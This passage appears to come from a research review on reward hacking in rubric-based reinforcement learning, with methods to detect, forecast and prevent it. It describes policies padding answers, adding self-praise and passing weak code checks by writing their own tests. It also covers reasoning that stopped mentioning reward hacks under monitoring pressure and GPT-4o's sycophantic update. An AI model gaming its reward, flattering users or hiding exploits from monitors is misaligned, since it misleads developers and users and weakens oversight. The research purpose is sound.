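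The training data were 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. In each domain, Mahmoud and colleagues trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, keeping all other settings the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the results but took no part in training.

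The panel's grades are a second opinion rather than ground truth, because its members matched expert grades only about as well as the strong verifier did. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and failures equal weight. The strong verifier scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak verifier scored 76.3 and 74.5.

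### Two measurements of the same verifier

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each verifier with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers. During training, they calculated an exploitation rate every 25 steps on 300 test prompts. The rate was the share, by weight, of the verifier's newly credited criteria (those it had not credited 25 steps earlier) that all three panel members rejected.

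| Verifier and domain | Agreement before training | False positives before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The figures in the top row have different denominators, so they don't show an error rate growing from 10% to 65%. The 10.3% is a share of all criteria, including those the verifier rejected. If a verifier credits 30 of 100 criteria and 10 of those credits are wrong, its false-positive rate on this measure is 10%, but a third of its credits are wrong. The exploitation rate covers only new credits. Mistakes may be common among these even if the policy has learned nothing, since an answer that has barely changed can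 gain credit because the verifier happened to misjudge it this time. The panel's rule also differs. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes the exploitation rate lower than a majority vote would.

The 39% and 65% rates can be compared because the verifier, panel, prompts and definition all stayed the same. The rise shows that false credit made up a growing share of the policy's new credit. That share can grow even if the number of false credits doesn't. If 39 of 100 new credits are false at first, and later 39 of 60, the rate rises from 39% to 65% only because real gains have become rarer. Real gains did stop in the medical run. The panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the weak verifier's score kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started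 near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The test on old outputs would have helped in choosing between these verifiers, because the four false-positive rates in the table are in the same order as the four exploitation rates. But the false-positive rates didn't indicate that one verifier's exploitation rate would climb while the other's stayed level.

The absolute figures also depend on the reference check. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics with answers that attackers wrote to exploit them. The exploitation rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7% depending on how the reference check was configured, with the same 45 rubrics, attack answers and judge's scores each time.

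Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and used GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained model scored 0.214. Training with the weak verifier raised the score to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

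### The same mistakes, more often

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 false credits from the four runs into three types:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, it named a side effect but not what to do about it.
- In 34.6%, the verifier credited something that the answer implied or left out, such as a warning that a reader could infer.
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but lacked the specific point, as when it mentioned drug interactions in general but not the one in the criterion.

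The weak verifier produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both verifiers, in both domains and throughout training. A developer could therefore learn from old outputs which kinds of mistake to expect, though not how many. Knowing about a mistake may not be enough to prevent it, since the verifiers already had instructions to reject answers that met only part of a criterion, and the most common subtype of false credit was still for an answer that met only one of two joint requirements. GPT-5.4 wrote all the descriptions of what had gone wrong, which may make the mix look more uniform than it is.

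*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit before training can predict how a policy will fail. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request. A program could calculate exactly which facts had decided each case, so they knew the true reward. They built faulty verifiers and measured how often each gave the worse of two explanations the higher score, and whether its scores tended to be too high or too low.

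One verifier checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient to justify the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant facts. In the audit, it scored explanations too high and ranked the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time. In one run, the policy learned to cite nearly everything, and its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the verifier's score reached 0.940. Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. A verifier with random errors on 15% of facts tended to score explanations too low. The true reward of the policy trained on it also fell, to 0.678, but the policy did not learn to add irrelevant facts. A verifier with an outdated rule mostly ranked explanations correctly and did no clear harm.

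The audit predicted the kind of failure but not its size. The sufficiency verifier lowered true reward by 0.218 points in the original experiment and by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs with other software, models and settings. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also finds that a verifier's overall error rate poorly predicts how training will turn out. On a fairly simple task, systematic errors led to slow learning, an early plateau or a collapse, depending on their pattern.

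GPT-4o-mini tended to give too much credit in both domains Mahmoud and colleagues studied, which was the more dangerous kind of error in Arunkumar and colleagues' results. But Arunkumar and colleagues wrote padded explanations specially for their audit, and a log from before training might contain too few such explanations to reveal the problem.

### A stopping signal without a judge

Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate the probability that the same policy would give those answers with and without the rubric:

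gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

The gap is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would if the rubric were in its instructions. Those answers are a good target. Even before training, the panel gave the model's answers 0.75 when its instructions included the medical rubric, about twice the best score that the policy trained with the weak verifier reached without the rubric.

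Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The weak verifier's own score peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. In the three medical runs with different model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the verifier's peak. The gap was an accurate signal, but continuing to train did little harm in these runs. It also requires a policy in training, so it can help with a pilot but not with a backtest.

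### When the rubric leaves something out

Better verification did not solve the problem of omission. After medical training with the strong verifier, the panel members preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

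| | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain this. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about correctness or things to avoid made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest gain for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of criteria met for correctness and things to avoid fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

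Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria contained more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations, and they did not train on a rebalanced rubric to test the explanation.

The judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which may have widened the gap. On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Each configuration also had only one training run. Still, all three judges separately rated the trained policy lower overall, and the pattern appeared in all four runs. With the weak verifier, the drop in overall medical quality was more than twice as large.

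A developer can look for omission before training by adding up the weight on presence criteria, which requires no outputs, and by having judges compare logged answers without seeing the rubric. As with the covariance rule, the judges must compare answers to the same prompt. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all prompts, meeting more criteria seemed unrelated to the number of incorrect claims, or even associated with fewer of them, because hard prompts led to both low rubric scores and more errors.

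### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, deliberately produce the kinds of bad answer that a log may lack. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps for each prompt:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task. For a question about the capital of France, it might name Paris and place it in Asia.
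2. The verifier checks that the answer gets full marks. A quality judge, which does not see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The repaired rubrics ranked 77.1% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired ones and 74.0% for the best competing method. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the gain did not come from much longer rubrics. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

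Clearer criteria also helped weak verifiers. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 63.4% to 71.5%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. The smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. For another policy, RubricArmor led the best competing method by only 0.3 points on the same measure.

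The paper acknowledges that these results are indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers did not track false credit during training. The attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer also used the same underlying model, so a defect that this model misses could survive every round. An attacker finds the exploits that a language model can think of when asked, which may differ from those that thousands of training updates uncover.

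### Dropping criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but scores answers at each training step on a random part of it, typically dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. It grades all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only on the steps that include that criterion.

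They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge on prompts from outside the training data. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
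| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best checkpoint would have preserved more quality than dropout did. Even with dropout, GPT-4o-mini credited 37.2% of medical criteria and 29.5% of science criteria that the stronger judge rejected.

Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the policy's answers differed most did even worse, at 27.0%. Dropping criteria with similar wording together usually worked better than dropping them separately, because a near-duplicate left in place could keep rewarding the same trick.

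Most of these figures come from single runs, and the one repeated setting varied by about 3 points. With half the medical criteria dropped, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The medical gains could therefore be largely chance, but the 7-point science gain at the largest size is harder to attribute to chance.

### Planting a flaw to see when a policy finds it

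Detectors are hard to test in ordinary training because nobody knows exactly when exploitation begins. To solve this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed called CHERRL, described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scores each answer by its rubric, and another adds 0.5 points if the answer has a feature the researchers chose to reward, such as self-praise. The researchers can then see when the total reward and the rubric score diverge.

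They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two tasks with each of four planted features. The model exploited the feature in six of the eight settings. For each of those six, they used the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, to calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did.

| Task and planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
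|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical, friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Following instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

The policy generally found a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced both together. Early outputs can therefore help predict when a policy will exploit a flaw the developer already knows about. Raising the reward also brought exploitation forward, from step 133 to step 70 when the bonus for certain words in medical answers went from 0.3 to 1.0. Six settings with one small policy are too few to establish a general rule.

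Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a language-model agent that looks for exploitation in the training log without access to the separate rubric scores. It compares early and late outputs, infers what trick the policy has learned and narrows down when the trick became common. Its best version found exploitation in all six runs and estimated the starting step with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time missed exploitation in three of the runs.

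The detector does not repair the reward, and it was tested only on single, planted flaws. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test could not show how often the detector raises false alarms. The agent also read each log after training ended, when late outputs made the exploitation easy to see. A developer who wants to stop a run in time would have only the early part of the log.

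## Pilot training runs: forecasting adaptation before the full run

The early part of a training run can also help a developer forecast the rest. A pilot is a short or small-scale run with the new reward that the developer does before the full one. Unlike the log, it contains outputs that the new reward has made more common.

Suppose a pilot with the side-effect rubric moves the medicine policy as far as a beta of 1 would. The policy's answers shift from 70% A, 25% B and 5% C (the partly false list) to 44% A, 42% B and 14% C. Average true quality rises from 0.655 to 0.671, so a developer who looked only at quality would probably go ahead with the full run.

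The mix of answers gives a different forecast. Relative to A, B has become 2.7 times as common and C 4.5 times as common. Under the exponential tilt, optimizing four times as hard raises these factors to the fourth power. The policy would give 2% A, 40% B and 58% C, with a true quality of 0.485. This calculation needs only counts from the log and the pilot, not the reward's scores or beta. It assumes that training follows the tilt and that someone has recognized C as a separate kind of answer.

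### Overoptimization curves

Forecasting from small runs goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how true quality rises and falls during optimization. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for true quality. The researchers used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model and tracked how the large model scored the policy's answers.

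They measured the policy's distance from the reference policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true quality followed

R = d × (a − b × d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d × (a − b × ln d).

Here a reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and b reflects how strongly the reward model's flaws reduce it later. Quality peaks at d = a / (2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

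As an invented example, suppose a developer runs a reinforcement learning pilot and measures a gain R of 0.923 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 4 nats and 1.291 at 16 nats. Because d is the square root of the divergence, its values are 2 and 4, and R/d falls from 0.461 to 0.323 as ln d rises by 0.693. Fitting R = d(a − b ln d) to these points gives b = 0.2 and a = 0.6, so the predicted gain peaks at d = e², or about 55 nats.

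| KL divergence, in nats | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.02 |

Small errors in the pilot can move the calculated peak a long way. A measurement at 16 nats that was 5% too high would put the peak at 100 nats, and one that was 5% too low would put it at 34. But the curve is flat near the top, so stopping at 100 nats would lose only 6% of the gain, and stopping at 34 would lose 2%.

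The choice of formula matters more here. The best-of-n formula can also fit both measurements, but it then peaks at 19 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that real data may not be enough to tell which shape is right. It tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's comparisons as a proxy for true quality. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. A pilot that stops far below the peak is unlikely to distinguish the two.

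The best-of-n formula has passed a stricter test than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats. They checked the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the early part of runs they had already completed. That formula also implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so it probably does not describe the first steps of training.

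Their other results help show which small runs are informative. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, and b fell smoothly as size increased, so runs with small reward models could predict the peak for larger ones. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. That is encouraging for pilots with small policies, though it rests on only two sizes. Best-of-n used far less KL divergence than reinforcement learning for the same improvement, so a developer can't use KL divergence to predict one method's curve from the other's.

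*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* explains why the square root appears and adds the amount of preference data. In its model, the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. No policy can then gain more than

σ × √( 2 × min{ KL, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and p is the share of all possible answers that are suitable for a given prompt. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore adds only about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence that a developer can profitably use.

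The paper tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the stand-in for true quality and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of ln M. The fit was slightly looser with noisy preferences, and for the smallest reward model, ln M fitted about as well as its square root. All these tests used best-of-n or reweighted samples, so the 2.3 nats are not a KL budget for reinforcement learning, which uses KL less efficiently.

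### SimHack: simulating when reward hacking takes over

An average quality curve doesn't show when a particular exploit will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts this by simulating a training run from records of smaller runs. It defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

The models wrote code for programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check, included as a deliberate loophole. In one environment the model could pass the weaker check by writing its own test function, and in the other by handling only the examples in the prompt. A detector classified each answer as correct, hacking or other.

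A training recipe consists of a starting model, an order of prompts and settings such as the learning rate. To forecast a new recipe, SimHack goes through these steps:

1. Sample answers from the starting model, and estimate the probabilities of correct, hacking and other answers for each prompt.
2. Select the prompts for the next training step as the recipe specifies, and randomly draw a batch of behaviors from their probabilities.
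3. Compare the reward of each draw with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does, and use the results to update the probabilities for all prompts.
4. Continue to the end of the run and record the onset. Then repeat the simulation with new random draws to get a distribution of onset times.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are hacks at the start of training. Sampling 16 answers gives a 15% chance of including at least one hack that training could reinforce, while sampling 64 gives a 47% chance. This fits the finding that sampling more answers per prompt can make hacking start earlier.

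The update works with log-odds. For each prompt, the simulator tracks Δ, the change so far in the log-odds of correct or hacking answers relative to other answers. Apart from some smoothing over time, each step adds

rate × (A × Δ + B)

to Δ. The rate follows the learning-rate schedule, while A and B depend on the sampled batch. A strengthens or weakens existing changes, and B adds new ones, including the effect of a hack on one prompt on the model's behavior on others. If an update added 1 to the log-odds of hacking in the example, the share of hacks would rise from 1% to 2.7%. Deng and colleagues chose the simulator's parameters to make the behavior recorded in real reference runs as probable as possible.

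The SimHack experiments included 325 runs with 33 recipes, which produced more than 19.3 million answers and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. For the main test, SimHack was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. It then predicted the results of eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model, using 100 simulations for each.

Each of these recipes had ten real runs. Deng and colleagues repeatedly split the ten at random into two groups of five, using one group as the outcome to predict and the other as a competing forecast.

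| | SimHack | Five real runs of the target recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation of onset across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when predicting early onsets (20th percentile) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The real runs did worse because runs with identical settings vary so much. If onset times follow a bell curve, a 23.5% error between two medians of five runs implies that two single runs with the same settings would differ by roughly 44% on average. A developer with one run per reward could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the reward. SimHack had almost no advantage for unusually early onsets, which matter most when deciding how long it is safe to train.

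The simulator also needs little compute. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four prompt orders and tested them in real training. Hacking set in 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the share of honest correct solutions before that point was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

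These tests varied model size, prompt order, answers per prompt and learning rate within known environments, but they never changed the reward, which is the main limitation for a developer who wants to change one. To simulate the other loophole, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack again to runs from that environment. A developer could in principle put a new reward's scores into step 3, but the new reward may also create an exploit that no reference run contains. Nobody has shown that the learned update, which seems to be structural for the recipe changes tested, is also structural for changes of reward.

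### Traits that the reward doesn't mention

A pilot can also show how traits outside the reward change. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, measure this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For any trait that can be scored from a prompt and its answer,

change in the trait = covariance of the trait with w,

where w is an answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before it. The covariance rule for side effects used the reward in place of w, which made it a forecast but only an approximate one. The Price equation is exact, but it requires the updated policy, so it is useful once a pilot has begun.

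Soubki and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They measured how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model, a form of sycophancy. The equation closely tracked this side effect over 100 updates. When the suggestions were right half the time, the three seeds did not all behave alike, so a single pilot run could have given the wrong impression of the side effect.

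Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help a developer find which part of a new rubric caused an unwanted change.

### Why a measure in the reward stops being neutral

A developer needs to judge a pilot run by measures that were not part of its reward. Training reinforces answers that score well, including some that do so only because of errors in the reward function. The increase in reward therefore overstates how much the answers have improved.

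Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which the reward is true quality plus an unrelated error and both follow bell curves:

expected quality above average = reward above average × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

If true quality and the reward's error have equal variance, answers that score 2 points above average on the reward will average only 1 point above in true quality. A separate judge whose errors were unrelated to the reward's would, on average, correctly score these answers 1 point above average. But if half the variance of the reward's error came from a bias the judge shares, such as a preference for long answers, the judge's scores would average 1.5 points above.

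Lambert describes an inexpensive check: split a preference dataset in half, train a reward model on each half, then train the agent with one reward model and test it with the other. This can reveal errors caused by the particular comparisons in the training half. It is less likely to reveal the raters' biases, because the same raters judged both halves.

Information about how a model works can lose its value in the same way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who needs a measure to check a new reward should therefore leave that measure out of the reward.

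### A proposed pilot for a new reward or rubric

The following design is a proposal inferred from this evidence, not an established procedure:

1. Train one group of runs with the old reward and another with the new one, from the same starting model and on the same prompts. Further training can change a model even under the old reward, so comparing the model before and after training is not enough.
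2. Repeat each arm, as such a group is called, with several random seeds.
3. Before starting, write down the expected true quality, answer length and share of each known kind of answer. Include forecasts from the log, so that the pilot also tests the backtest.
4. Save regular checkpoints and compare the two arms at equal KL divergence.
5. Have people and models judge the answers without knowing which arm produced them. Neither their judgments nor a reward model trained on them should have been part of either reward.
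6. Collect fresh human labels on the newest outputs from both arms, because a judge that was accurate on old answers may fail on new ones.
7. Decide in advance when to stop.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much identical runs differ. The two identical runs with rubric dropout differed by 3.1 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two arms is the standard deviation times √(2/n), where n is the number of runs in each arm. For a 2-point difference to be twice its standard error, the developer would need about ten runs per arm, and for a 4-point difference, about three. Two runs give a very rough estimate of the variation, so it would be better to estimate it from past runs with the old reward.

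Comparing arms at equal KL divergence also helps when the new reward moves the policy twice as far in the same number of steps. Otherwise, the new reward may look worse only because its arm has gone past its peak. But KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimization because, as Gao and colleagues note, a policy can change in ways that increase it without affecting the reward or true quality. Plotting quality against KL divergence for every run and comparing each arm's best checkpoint are therefore useful additional checks.

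A stopping rule might end a run when the independent judges' average score has been clearly below its best value at two checkpoints in a row, or when false claims have doubled. For rubrics, the exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap could also serve as warnings. The developer should choose the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its quality on another, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually higher than that checkpoint's true quality.

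The fresh labels can also serve to train a new reward model for another round. In that case the outputs that judge the result should have their own labels, which the new reward model never sees. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of splitting the same total distance d into k rounds as

b × d × ln k.

At the peak in the earlier example, four rounds would add 0.2 × 7.4 × ln 4, or about 2.0 standard deviations, to a gain of 1.48. This estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes that a and b stay the same after every retraining and that the distances covered in each round add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

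### Longer runs and more capable models

A pilot may cover much less of the full run than its number of steps suggests. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A pilot with a fifth of the steps would then reach only about 4% of the final KL divergence. In the example with a peak at 55 nats, such a pilot would show steady progress whether the full run ended at the peak or went on to 100 nats.

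Longer runs also sample more rare answers. A pilot of 100 steps with 256 answers each would have a 2.5% chance of drawing answer E, the one-in-a-million list. A full run of 10,000 steps with 1,024 answers each would almost certainly draw it, even if training had not made it more likely. Developers can partly make up for the pilot's smaller sample by writing such answers themselves and checking how the new reward scores them.

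Running the pilot on a different model from the full run adds another uncertainty. SimHack's forecasts carried over from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but both models were Qwen3 models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models generalize a tendency to hack across coding problems much more readily than Qwen3 models do. A pilot on Qwen3 could therefore make a reward look safer than it would be for GPT-OSS.

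A more capable model may also find exploits that a smaller one can't carry out. If SimHack's detector didn't recognize an exploit, SimHack would count it as "other", or even as "correct". Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and warned that their curves may not hold for models that are. A developer can reduce this risk by repeating the pilot at several model sizes and, when the full run starts, comparing its early checkpoints with the forecast.

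Even a pilot with the final model and the full number of steps would normally use stored prompts. It would show how the policy adapts to the new reward, but not how users change their questions once they receive the policy's answers.

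## Live pilots: users and raters adapt too

In a live pilot, a developer gives a newly trained model to some users while the others keep the old one. This is usually an A/B test, which assigns users to the two models at random and compares the results. Users write new prompts during the pilot, so it can reveal changes in what they ask as well as in what the model answers. However, a pilot can miss a serious problem if it is short or measures the wrong things.

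### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a failure. The company had prepared an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that combined several changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

Before launch, offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the few users in an A/B test seemed to like the updated model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it.

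The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

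None of OpenAI's required pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward, so the test partly measured what training had just increased.

The medicine example shows how this can mislead. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of As (no side effects named), 70% of Bs (true side effects) and 75% of Cs (long, partly false lists). Cs rate highest because a long list looks thorough and few people check it. If hard training changed the mix of answers from 70% A, 25% B and 5% C to 2% A, 40% B and 58% C, the thumbs-up rate would rise from 63% to 73%, but true quality would fall.

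The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence about adaptation. The problem became clear within days, and the model may have been just as sycophantic during the A/B test, so users may not have changed their behavior. The case also doesn't show that the thumbs signal alone was responsible. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have contributed. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

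OpenAI did notice a slower change in its users, who had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery can do more harm in those conversations, and an old log would contain fewer of them.

OpenAI announced that behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, improve its offline and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates. Some launches would have an extra "alpha" phase for volunteers. Volunteers may find problems that other tests miss, but they are not a random sample, so their ratings can't show how most users will respond.

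### What replaying old prompts leaves out

Replaying logged prompts on the new model takes less effort than a live pilot, but people wrote those prompts for the old model. If the new model can follow longer instructions, users may start writing them. Replaying whole conversations is even harder, because a user's second message was a reply to the old model's first answer.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much a replay can miss. They asked people to recreate a target image by writing prompts for an image model. Each person had 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts, and the top fifth earned an $8 bonus. The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote the prompts. The analysis covered 1,893 people.

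A program scored each image by its similarity to the target. DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2 users, or about 0.19 standard deviations. If Q is average similarity, this gain has two parts:

gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)].

A replay measures the first bracket. Jahani and colleagues estimated both brackets by running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on each model and comparing them with the prompts DALL-E 3 users had written.

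| Source of the gain | Increase in similarity | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better model, same prompts | 0.0084 | 51% |
| Prompts adapted to the better model | 0.0079 | 48% |

A replay would therefore have found only about half of the improvement. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts 24% longer than DALL-E 2 users did, and the difference grew over their ten attempts. Their prompts gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, so even if the old model's log had contained a few such prompts, it would not have shown their value. GPT-4's rewriting of prompts removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, often by adding details the user hadn't wanted.

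The even split is less certain than it looks. The effect of adapted prompts had a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.001 to 0.015. The experiment also tested only one upgrade in ability, on one kind of task, in sessions of less than half an hour. A new reward may change a chatbot's style more than its ability, and people may take much longer to adjust to a change in style.

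### Users who learn to ignore ads

Showing more ads on a search engine can raise revenue at first, but people who see many poor ads may slowly learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this learning among its search users separately from the immediate effect of a change.

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer was not enough. The immediate effect of a change varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and these variations can be larger than the effect of learning. The researchers therefore used two comparisons between groups that were seeing the same version:

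- After several months of an A/B test, both groups get the same version for a while, which is called a post-period. Any remaining difference in their behavior comes from what they experienced earlier.
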